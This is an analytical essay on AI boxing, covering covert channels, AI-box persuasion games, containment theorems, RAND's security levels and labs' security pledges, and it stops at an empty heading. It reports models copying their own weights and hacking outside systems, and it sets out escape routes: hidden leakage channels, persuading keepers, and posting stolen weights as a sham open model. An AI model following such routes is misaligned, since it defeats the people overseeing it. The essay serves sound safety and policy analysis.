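# Can AI boxing stay secure for decades, and will fear of espionage make labs secure it?

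## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI boxing means confining an AI system with physical and digital barriers. A developer might run the system in a guarded building, cut or narrow its connections to the internet, and let only a few people give it tasks or read its answers. Alignment, the better-known approach to AI safety, aims to give a system goals that people approve of. Boxing is meant to limit what the system can do even if alignment has failed or nobody can tell whether it has worked.

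Boxes cost money and slow down work, so a company in a competitive market might not bother with one. A hopeful argument answers this worry. Rival companies and foreign states want to steal the best models, which gives the labs that build them a selfish reason to lock them up, and the locks that keep thieves out may also keep the AI in. On this view labs are already climbing a ladder of security levels, and a system at the top of the ladder could stay boxed for decades. Could it, and will fear of espionage get the labs that far? The argument has five premises:

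1. A box can hold a system more capable than its keepers.
2. Labs can reach a security level that stops the ablest attackers.
3. What stops spies also stops the AI.
4. Fear of espionage will make labs pay for that security.
5. Protection, once reached, can last for decades.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They are not really independent, since a lab that spends heavily on security is also more likely to achieve it, but modest doubts about each premise still add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

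The premises also have different defenders. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defends premise 2 in his essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025). He thinks that labs can protect their most capable models even from states if governments and companies share the cost. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is trying to make that possible. Its name refers to the highest of the five security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). One of the task force's leaders said in the talk *Security* that the group wants US labs to have the option of SL5 within three years.

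Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expresses the fear in premise 4 most strongly. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world. But this fear may not lead companies to spend on security. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on the safety practices of AI companies, argues that SL5 would slow a company down so much that none plans to adopt it alone. Brundage largely agrees, so he doubts premise 4 even though he defends premise 2. He expects companies to do what they think they can afford, and expects that to fall short of stopping a capable state.

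If premise 3 is false, a lab could spend billions keeping spies out and still fail to box its AI. The premise is easy to overlook because the word "security" covers both tasks.

### What weights are and who needs them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who work on security usually follow RAND in using "weights" for all the numbers a model learns in training.

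Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per weight, and the file fits on a portable drive. Brundage imagines someone writing out a model's weights by hand at one per second, which would take about 89,000 years for Kimi K3.

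The file sits on storage servers in a data centre. To run the model, software copies the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually several because no single chip has room for them all. NVIDIA's instructions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable model, describe a file of about 865 gigabytes running on eight chips, with a first launch that can take up to 90 minutes. A company with millions of users keeps many such groups of chips running, often in several buildings, and each group holds a copy of the weights. Any of these copies could be stolen, so RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems.

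According to RAND, a thief who has the file of weights needs only two more things: enough chips to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the file. Chips are harder to get, but not very hard for a state. Eight fit in one server, and even a medium-sized company could obtain the 64 or more that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Serving millions of people or running thousands of copies at once takes far more chips. But the thief avoids the expense of training the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with a finished model.

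The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues point out that whoever holds the weights can strip out the safeguards, and that the developer cannot recall or patch the copy. For boxing, this matters more than the lost money, because nothing obliges the thief to build a box. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had already shared those models with outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a determined lab can guard a file it has never shared.

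Almost nobody who uses a model needs the file containing its weights. When someone asks a chatbot a question, they send text to a data centre and get text back, while the weights stay where they are. The same is true when a company builds a product on a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. According to Brundage, most researchers inside the labs can manage without direct access too. RAND concludes that an interface that answers queries but cannot copy the file would serve most purposes.

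Weights are also easier to protect because they take up far more space than a model's answers. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so Kimi K3's file is as large as about 260 million such answers. A channel can therefore carry enough data for useful work but far too little for anyone to steal the weights quickly. This advantage is greatest for a model with few users, since a popular chatbot may send out 260 million answers' worth of text in a day. In May 2025, Anthropic described an early version of this defence, which limits the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights and requires two people to authorise any access to the weights. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

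Some engineers work directly with the weights, and Brundage concedes that restricting access makes it harder for the people shut out to contribute.

A box around the weights also leaves other secrets outside. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the weights, which a lab can gather on secured servers, with the know-how for building better models, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of someone else's. Both routes help others build a similar system that nobody has boxed, even though the original stays in its box.

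### Four ways a box can fail

**Theft by outsiders** means that someone outside the lab obtains the weights, whether by hacking, tampering with equipment or recruiting an employee. For example, a foreign intelligence service might pay a data-centre technician to replace a network card with a doctored one that sends out the weights in small pieces over six months. The AI plays no part in this and could be well behaved. Such a theft would count against premise 2, that labs can stop the most capable attackers.

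In **self-exfiltration**, the AI itself moves its weights out of the lab. For example, a lab might let its best model maintain the software the model runs on. The model could then find a zero-day, a flaw the lab does not yet know about, in the storage system, copy its weights to servers rented under a false name, and start a second copy there. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study of a much simpler version. The researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity.

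An escaping model, like a human thief, has to move a very large file and find chips to run it on at the other end. This similarity is the best reason to believe premise 3. But the model starts on the inside, perhaps with valid passwords and better knowledge of the system than any spy has. If the lab's defences would stop a spy but don't stop the model, premise 3 is false. If no defence that people could build would stop the model, premise 1 is false too.

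**Unauthorised action.** An AI can do harm outside its box without its weights leaving. Suppose a lab asks a model to repair a failing software test. The model finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter a supplier's computers, and changes records there so that the test passes. The commands take up a few kilobytes, so a limit designed to catch a terabyte leaving the building would not detect them. This is the most direct threat to premise 3, and it is no longer only hypothetical. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models under test had hacked outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). RAND's security levels do not cover this kind of failure because the 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

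**Persuasion.** The people in charge of a box can decide to open it. For example, a medical model that has worked for two years on a computer with no outside connection might tell the night shift that a patient will die unless it can consult a hospital database at once, and a tired supervisor might plug in the cable. The model may be lying, or it may be right about the patient and still be dangerous. People may also decide to open the box without any urging from the model. Bengio and colleagues note that some people may want to lift restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons as emotional attachments to these systems grow. An executive who sees a competitor pulling ahead may do so for commercial reasons.

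Persuasion threatens premise 1 because the keepers are part of the box and, under that premise, the system is more capable than they are. It also threatens premise 5 because a box will have many keepers and probably several owners over thirty years, and the system needs to persuade only one group with enough authority to open it.

### What "secure for decades" means

"Secure for decades" can refer to a single file, as when a lab trains a model in 2026 and nobody outside has obtained its weights by 2056. It can also refer to a practice, in which labs box each new model, year after year, and the boxing never fails badly. Boxing fails badly if the weights of a dangerous model get out for good or a boxed system causes serious harm outside. If an agent enters a system without permission but the lab catches it within the hour, that is a less serious failure of the box.

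Keeping one file secret is the easier task, but the file may eventually be worth little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Ten years at that pace would bring fifteen halvings, so a rival could train a model equal to the 2026 one with roughly 1/33,000 of the original computing power. The pace may well change, but even at half that speed, the old file would lose most of its value long before 2056, and a lab could guard it perfectly while the same abilities spread by other routes.

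Boxing is harder to sustain because the model in the box keeps changing, and each new one may be better than the last at finding flaws. Attackers' tools also improve over time. The lab has to rebuild its defences around new chips and train new staff while still wanting to sell access to the model. One careful lab is also not enough if others build equally dangerous systems and leave them unboxed.

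The hope behind boxing is that people can live safely alongside very capable AI for a long time, and only a lasting practice of boxing would achieve that. From here on, I therefore use "secure for decades" to mean that the practice stays secure, except where I refer explicitly to a single file.

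## Whether a more capable system can be confined at all

Several writers have argued that boxing a highly capable AI must fail however much a lab spends on it. If they are right, premise 1 is false and better security can only delay an escape. Some of their arguments are about computers, others are about the people who guard them, and one is a mathematical proof.

### Leaks that nobody designed

The problem is older than modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. A tax program, for example, has to read a customer's income to work out the tax. The customer can block it from sending messages or saving files where its owner can find them, but the program still shares a machine with other programs, and its owner may receive a copy of the bill for its use.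 Lampson noted that a program could hide a few tens of bits in the bill alone.

Lampson was more worried about covert channels, which are features of a system that carry information though they weren't built to. The tax program can compute hard for a second to signal a 1 and sit idle for a second to signal a 0. A second program on the same machine reads the signal by measuring how fast its own work runs. Other users' work adds noise, but a suitable code still gets the message through. He pointed out that this works as long as the tax program has some effect on the machine's performance, however small.

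A confined program can also leak information even if it can only read a file. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can therefore send a message by opening and closing the file, while a program outside keeps trying to write to it and counts each refusal as a 1 and each success as a 0.

The case against boxing follows from these examples. A useful program shares something with the outside world, and anything it shares can carry information if the program can change it and someone outside can see the change. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every such channel in even a moderately complex system. An AI that understands computers better than the people confining it do may find a channel they missed.

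Lampson also gave the best reply, which is that a customer who can accept some leakage can limit how much information the covert channels carry. He thought perfect confinement quite impractical, because it would forbid a program to call on any other program. Limiting leakage has been the practical aim ever since, because closing the covert channels completely slows a system unreasonably. Steven Lipner reached that conclusion in 1975, though he found that designers could close the ordinary storage channels with little loss of efficiency, according to a summary in lecture slides from Purdue University.

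Limiting the rate of leakage works well for a file as large as a model's weights but does little to protect small secrets. At one bit per second, Kimi K3's weights would take almost 400,000 years to leak, while a 20-character password would take less than three minutes.

Covert channels also need a receiver. A pattern in the processor's workload conveys nothing unless a person or program outside is watching for it and can decode it. Operators can remove many possible receivers by running nothing else on the same machine. This helps less if a lab runs thousands of copies of one model, since the copies might arrive at the same code without communicating.

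### Safe but useless

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that confining a superhuman machine could fail through the people who read its answers. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoners, and an eight-hour night shift is about 900 years.

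The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more general version of the argument in 2010. He imagined people developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and called this the "leakproof singularity". Nobody could learn anything from a box tight enough to be safe, because people have to observe the system to benefit from it, and observing it lets information out. They presumably also have some way to give the system more access, since many of the benefits depend on that. A system far more capable than people could work out what would make them grant that access. To prevent this, they would have to keep information about themselves from getting in, and even then the design of the simulated world might contain clues about them.

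But letting some information out is very different from letting the system out. Thinking quickly does not let Vinge's prisoners send more messages. If the masters accept one page a week, the prisoners can spend 19,000 years polishing it, but the masters still choose what kind of page to accept. They could accept only mathematical proofs, have a simple program check each line, and look only at the result. Polishing would not get an invalid proof past the program unless the program had a flaw.

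Even a very narrow channel can be useful. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) responded to Chalmers by proposing a stricter confinement protocol, which included the idea of letting the AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers are enough to pick one molecule out of a million for a laboratory to test, though the laboratory would have to treat it as a poison until tests showed otherwise. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an AI that can only answer questions could still manipulate people, and they could come to depend on it, but it would be strictly safer than a system free to act.

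Chalmers also saw some use in boxes. He expected a far superhuman system to escape if it wanted to, but thought a box could hold earlier systems long enough for people to study them. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, he disagreed with Yampolskiy's view that nobody should ever release such a system. He argued that someone will probably build an unconfined one anyway, so it would be better if the first were benign.

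The choice between safety and usefulness is therefore a matter of degree. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) distinguishes heavy containment from light containment. Heavy containment is backed by strong theoretical reasons to think even a superintelligence could not get around it. Light containment reduces a system's speed and function far less. It probably would not hold a superintelligence, but it could hold a weaker system, or stop a new one from escaping before its developers notice how capable it has become.

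A system can do valuable work such as proving theorems or ranking molecules inside a very tight box, but it cannot run a company's computers from there, because that work consists of acting on the outside world. Vinge and Chalmers are therefore most convincing about the uses that need the most access, which customers will also pay for.

### The AI-box games

Vinge and Chalmers both assume that a clever enough AI could talk its way out of confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, tested the idea with a game. One player pretends to be an AI in a box and the other plays its gatekeeper. They type messages to each other for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum.

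Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let him out. He later played three more games, for stakes of up to $5,000, according to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that quotes his account. He won one of these and lost two, then stopped with three wins in five games.

After the second game he wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Only the gatekeeper can open the box, and they can refuse for any reason or none, but they must keep talking until the time is up and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer first, the AI player can say it has provided one, and within the game the cure works. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

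The games are decent evidence against the belief that a determined person can always say no. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who said they could not imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them, and some of them gave in to a human within an evening. Other people have repeated the game since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one of those games.

But nobody else can examine what happened, because Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and decide that they would have resisted it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work in a real laboratory, or just thought that losing would teach people a useful lesson. Gatekeepers had very little to lose in the early games, and both of Yudkowsky's losses came when more money was at stake. This may mean that gatekeepers resist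 better when they have a reason to, but five games are too few to tell, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules also make the AI player's task harder in one way, by not counting tricks as a win. A gatekeeper who accepts a complicated blueprint or gives the AI a limited internet connection has not lost the game, although either might be enough for a real AI to escape.

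Experiments with real language models provide better evidence about persuasion, though they did not test confinement. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared leading models with people paid for successful persuasion. The models were more persuasive, and the study included attempts to deceive. But people complied less over repeated interactions, once they had found out that the AI was unreliable. Experienced keepers might therefore resist better than new ones, but a system trying to get out would have good reason to be reliable until it attempted to escape.

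All of this concerns a single gatekeeper who can open the box alone. A lab can instead require several people to approve any release and divide the keys among them. Anthropic has a small version of this, a rule that two people must authorise any access to its weights. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have the time.

Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of persuading any one keeper to open the box, which was Yudkowsky's success rate. Requiring a committee of five to agree would cut that chance to about 8 percent, if each keeper decides independently. That is still too high for a system that can keep trying. Over ten attempts, each with a new committee, the chance that at least one committee opens the box is about 55 percent.

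Real keepers would not be independent either. They work together, the same argument may appeal to all of them, and the first one persuaded can try to persuade the others. A lab can reduce these risks by choosing some keepers who never talk to the AI and see only a written case for release. It can also stop the AI from carrying knowledge of its researchers from one run to the next, as *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* recommends. Neither precaution helps if an executive who trusts the AI can abolish the committee of keepers.

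### The theorem about containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues went further, arguing that the limits of computation make total containment impossible in principle.

Their proof depends on the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and vice versa, so the procedure would be wrong either way.

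Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to show that nobody can write a perfect test for harmful programs:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm test. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T where it can't affect anything outside and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
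3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. The harm test, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T finishes. No procedure can do that for every T, so there is no perfect harm test.

They then assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, including programs like the one in step 2. On that assumption, nobody could predict in every case whether it would do harm.

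The proof about harm tests is sound, but the paper uses "containable" in an unusual sense. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. Most people would say that a lab had contained its machine if it sealed the machine in a vault and never read the output, but this doesn't meet the paper's definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

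A barrier that restricts all programs alike does not require a way to tell which ones are harmful. If a device lets only one page a day out of a building, the limit applies to every program inside, whether or not it is harmful and whether or not it ever finishes running. To trust the limit, engineers have to understand the device, which can be simple, but they don't have to predict what the AI will do.

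The theorem matters more for deciding what the page may contain, because no filter can pass every harmless output and block every harmful one. The lab can still use a filter that errs toward blocking, rejecting anything the lab cannot check along with much harmless material. This again makes the system less useful, but the lab can choose how much usefulness to give up.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, raised a different objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Engineers can often establish what a specific program will do, especially if they designed it to be easy to check, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.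 CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That suggestion is less practical now, because writing and running new programs is a large part of what AI agents do.

Another way around the theorem is to build AI that always halts after a finite number of steps, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Such a system can still do a lot of damage before it halts.

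Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests for harmful machines are possible. In the best case, the error rate could be as small as one likes but never zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, noted that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe and are confident for practical purposes. It questioned whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. The number of tests matters as well as the error rate. A filter that is wrong once in a million times would make about one mistake a day if it checked a million outputs a day.

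Systems that modify themselves are even harder to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check one fixed system on finite hardware, although the check may take impossibly long. He proves that no general algorithm can determine from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Using another AI to do the checking does not solve the problem, because any AI capable enough to do it would need checking too.

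He also shows how limited testing can fail. For any finite list of test inputs, some possible system behaves perfectly on the whole list and badly on everything else. He acknowledges that whether a particular lab's AI is such a system is an empirical question.

None of this proves that confinement must fail. Gumbau Mezquita includes boxing among the ways of trading generality for safety, because it cuts an AI off from outside networks and the means to act. But his result gives labs a good reason not to let a boxed system rewrite itself while running. They would have to stop it after each change and check the new version, whatever they had proved about the old one.

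### Choosing the starting position

Skeptics of AI boxing often compare it to playing chess against a much stronger player. A person playing Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. By the same reasoning, people who confine a superintelligence should expect it to escape even if they can't think of a way out.

The analogy depends on both sides starting with the same pieces, but an AI's keepers can choose the starting position. A player with only a king cannot beat a player with a king and a rook, however well they play, because no sequence of legal moves leads to a win. A boxed AI with no network connection and no memory of earlier runs is in a similar position, if the box works as its builders think it does.

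That condition matters because chess players know all the rules, and people who build computer systems do not. An unknown software flaw is like a legal move that only one player knows. The keepers also give pieces back to the system whenever they make the box more useful. Internet access might be worth a rook, and the ability to run programs on other machines a queen. A large enough advantage can still overcome a large difference in skill, but nobody knows how large it has to be against a system that hasn't been built yet. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for a simple box with few openings, and becomes doubtful when a lab needs a complicated box with many.

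### Leaving with help from outside

In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke argues that the need for chips makes escape harder for modern models than older writers expected. A leading model might need 20 or 30 of the most powerful chips. That hardware is worth millions of dollars, so the owner of a data centre would notice if a model took it over.

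But Goedecke also describes a way around this problem. The model copies its own weights out of the lab and posts them online as the first release of an invented company, perhaps with a website and a social media account to make the company look real. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models, which anyone may download, compete to offer the best new ones, so they install it on their own chips. Their customers then connect it to their own software. The model doesn't have to persuade anyone that an AI deserves its freedom, because people think they are getting a good free model. The lab would probably recognise its own work before long, but by then other companies would already be running it.

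This scenario still begins with stealing the model's weights, which Goedecke calls probably the hardest part. A lab that prevents the theft stops the plan before the invented company has anything to release. His argument does weaken the hope that an escaped model would be too large to survive. Hosting companies could make survival harder by asking for evidence of who trained a model before they run it, but the model would need only one host that failed to check properly.

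Security measures can't confine a model once its owner publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The owner has the right to do this, so the model gets out without a stolen password or hidden channel. A model that wanted to get out might only need to seem safe enough to release, though a model with no such wish would get out the same way.

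## The five security levels and where the labs stand

Arguments about premise 2, that labs can stop the most capable attackers, usually rely on the scale RAND published in 2024. To build it, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed the ways someone could steal a model's weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what a lab would need to stop them.

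### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

They found 38 methods. Some are ordinary crimes, such as guessing a password or bribing an employee. Others need a state's resources, such as picking up the faint signals that leak from electronic equipment, or sending soldiers to take over the building. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it, if several experts vouched that it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

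Many of the simple methods work. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

A lab also can't make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. A lab that spends heavily on stopping hackers can still lose its weights to a bribed technician, or to someone who finds a spare copy on a poorly guarded server.

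The experts scored how feasible each method would be for five grades of attacker. Eight methods got the lowest possible score for the three weaker grades but a higher one for the strongest attackers. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these eight methods.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC) and matches each grade to a security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. The table lists rough upper limits on the resources attackers have for one operation.

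| Attacker | Typical case | People | Time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or disgruntled employee | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
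| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the ablest states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps are very uneven. An OC5 operation can cost a thousand times as much as an OC3 one, and even that understates the difference. RAND points out that states build up tools and secret access over many years and reuse them, so each new operation costs them much less than it would cost anyone starting from nothing.

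The same state can mount operations of different grades. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. So whether SL4 would be enough depends on how badly a state wants the weights. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency, labs will need SL5.

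Even SL5 does not guarantee security. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. If a lab could stop 90 percent of them, it would still have about a 41 percent chance of losing its weights at least once over five operations. If a box has to last for decades, the most capable states would have time to try more than once.

### What a lab has to add at each level

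At SL1, a company follows ordinary good practice, such as keeping its software reasonably up to date and asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. This stops amateurs but few other attackers.

To reach SL2, the company keeps its weights on servers, not on employees' own machines, and has outsiders test its defences. It still has little protection against its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.

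SL3 deals with that risk. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and nobody can carry out the most sensitive operations alone. The lab also has to assume that an attacker already has some undetected access.

At SL4, the lab stops relying on software at the most critical points. A physical device limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, so a hacker who takes control of the software can't raise the limit. The lab also uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while a chip is using them. RAND expects these measures to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the earlier ones.

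At SL5, the lab keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users. It makes critical software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable supplier. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, if the isolated system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find out why.

The number of independent layers of security rises as well, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, two layers would let through one attack in nine, four would let through one in 81, and eight about one in 6,600. In practice, one administrator may hold the passwords to several layers, or all of them may use the same chip, so a lab that counts eight layers may have fewer independent ones.

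RAND offers these lists as estimates of the minimum a lab would need, not as a formal standard. A lab could adopt every SL3 measure, set one up badly, and still lose its weights to a criminal gang. Someone who says that a lab is "at SL3" may mean that it has adopted the measures or that it could stop the attackers.

### What the experts could not agree on

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed about almost everything that matters for boxing at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, including states. If so, labs are close to the security that premise 2 requires. Others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation, in which case the premise is false.

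Past breaches count against the first group. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. But these cases don't prove the second group right. An intelligence agency has to share secrets among thousands of people, and many of those secrets are small enough to remember. A lab can keep its weights in a few places and watch for attempts to move a very large file out.

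Experts also disagreed about how practical this advantage is. Some said that limits on the flow of data would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unrealistic.

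RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But it left out measures that would need new research or that might turn out to be infeasible. It thought labs would need years of engineering to reach SL5, probably with help from national security agencies. This fits Brundage's version of premise 2, in which governments share the cost.

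### What the labs have promised

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. They didn't specify which attackers they would be able to stop.

Anthropic became more specific that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's protection to how dangerous the model could be. The policy's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are separate from RAND's levels despite the similar numbers. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could steal them only at significant expense.

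Anthropic later narrowed this promise. In October 2024 it excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later, it applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4. The first change was arguably honest, since no company could have kept the original promise against a determined state. The second is harder to defend, because a standard does little to restrain a company that can relax it a week before having to meet it.

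The third version of the policy, from February 2026, relies less on binding promises. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other areas, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will publicly grade its own progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy leaves the company with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. His objection applies to security too, because a company that sets its own goals can also lower them.

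A public goal can still put some pressure on a company that misses it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how labs protect their internal models, credits the roadmap with showing how far Anthropic's security is from where the company wants it to be in about a year. Outside checks could add to the pressure. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust didn't use that power for the August report.

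The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company to harden its security against theft by the time a model reached "high" risk. OpenAI later added that models it expects to reach the higher "Critical" level need extra security during development, even if it never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this as a rare exception, since most companies' policies pay little attention to unreleased models. But the essay also criticises OpenAI for leaving the details vague or missing, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its word.

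Google DeepMind has tied its framework most closely to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it, but did not recommend SL5 for any model. Google meant these recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

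### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. That policy's ASL-3 standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams. But Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and other large companies, some of which build competing models. Habryka thought a team inside one of these companies, with control of the building and the machines, could probably take the weights. If so, Anthropic's security could be no better than that of the companies it rents from.

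Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Clinton's reply answers the charge that Anthropic had quietly exempted its cloud providers. It doesn't show that the protections would work against a provider that wanted the weights, which was Habryka's main point. Confidential computing would help, since it is designed to protect data from whoever owns the machine, but RAND does not expect it until SL4. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what Anthropic and its providers have installed.

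According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report lists ten controls. They include the data limits and two-person rule that Anthropic described in 2025, as well as a rule that only programs on an approved list can run. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the approved list as an SL4 measure, but the data limits only as a step towards SL4, because Anthropic enforces them in the network and RAND wants them enforced in hardware. Anthropic has blacked out its caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents everyone else from judging how well the controls work.

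### The ratings of December 2026

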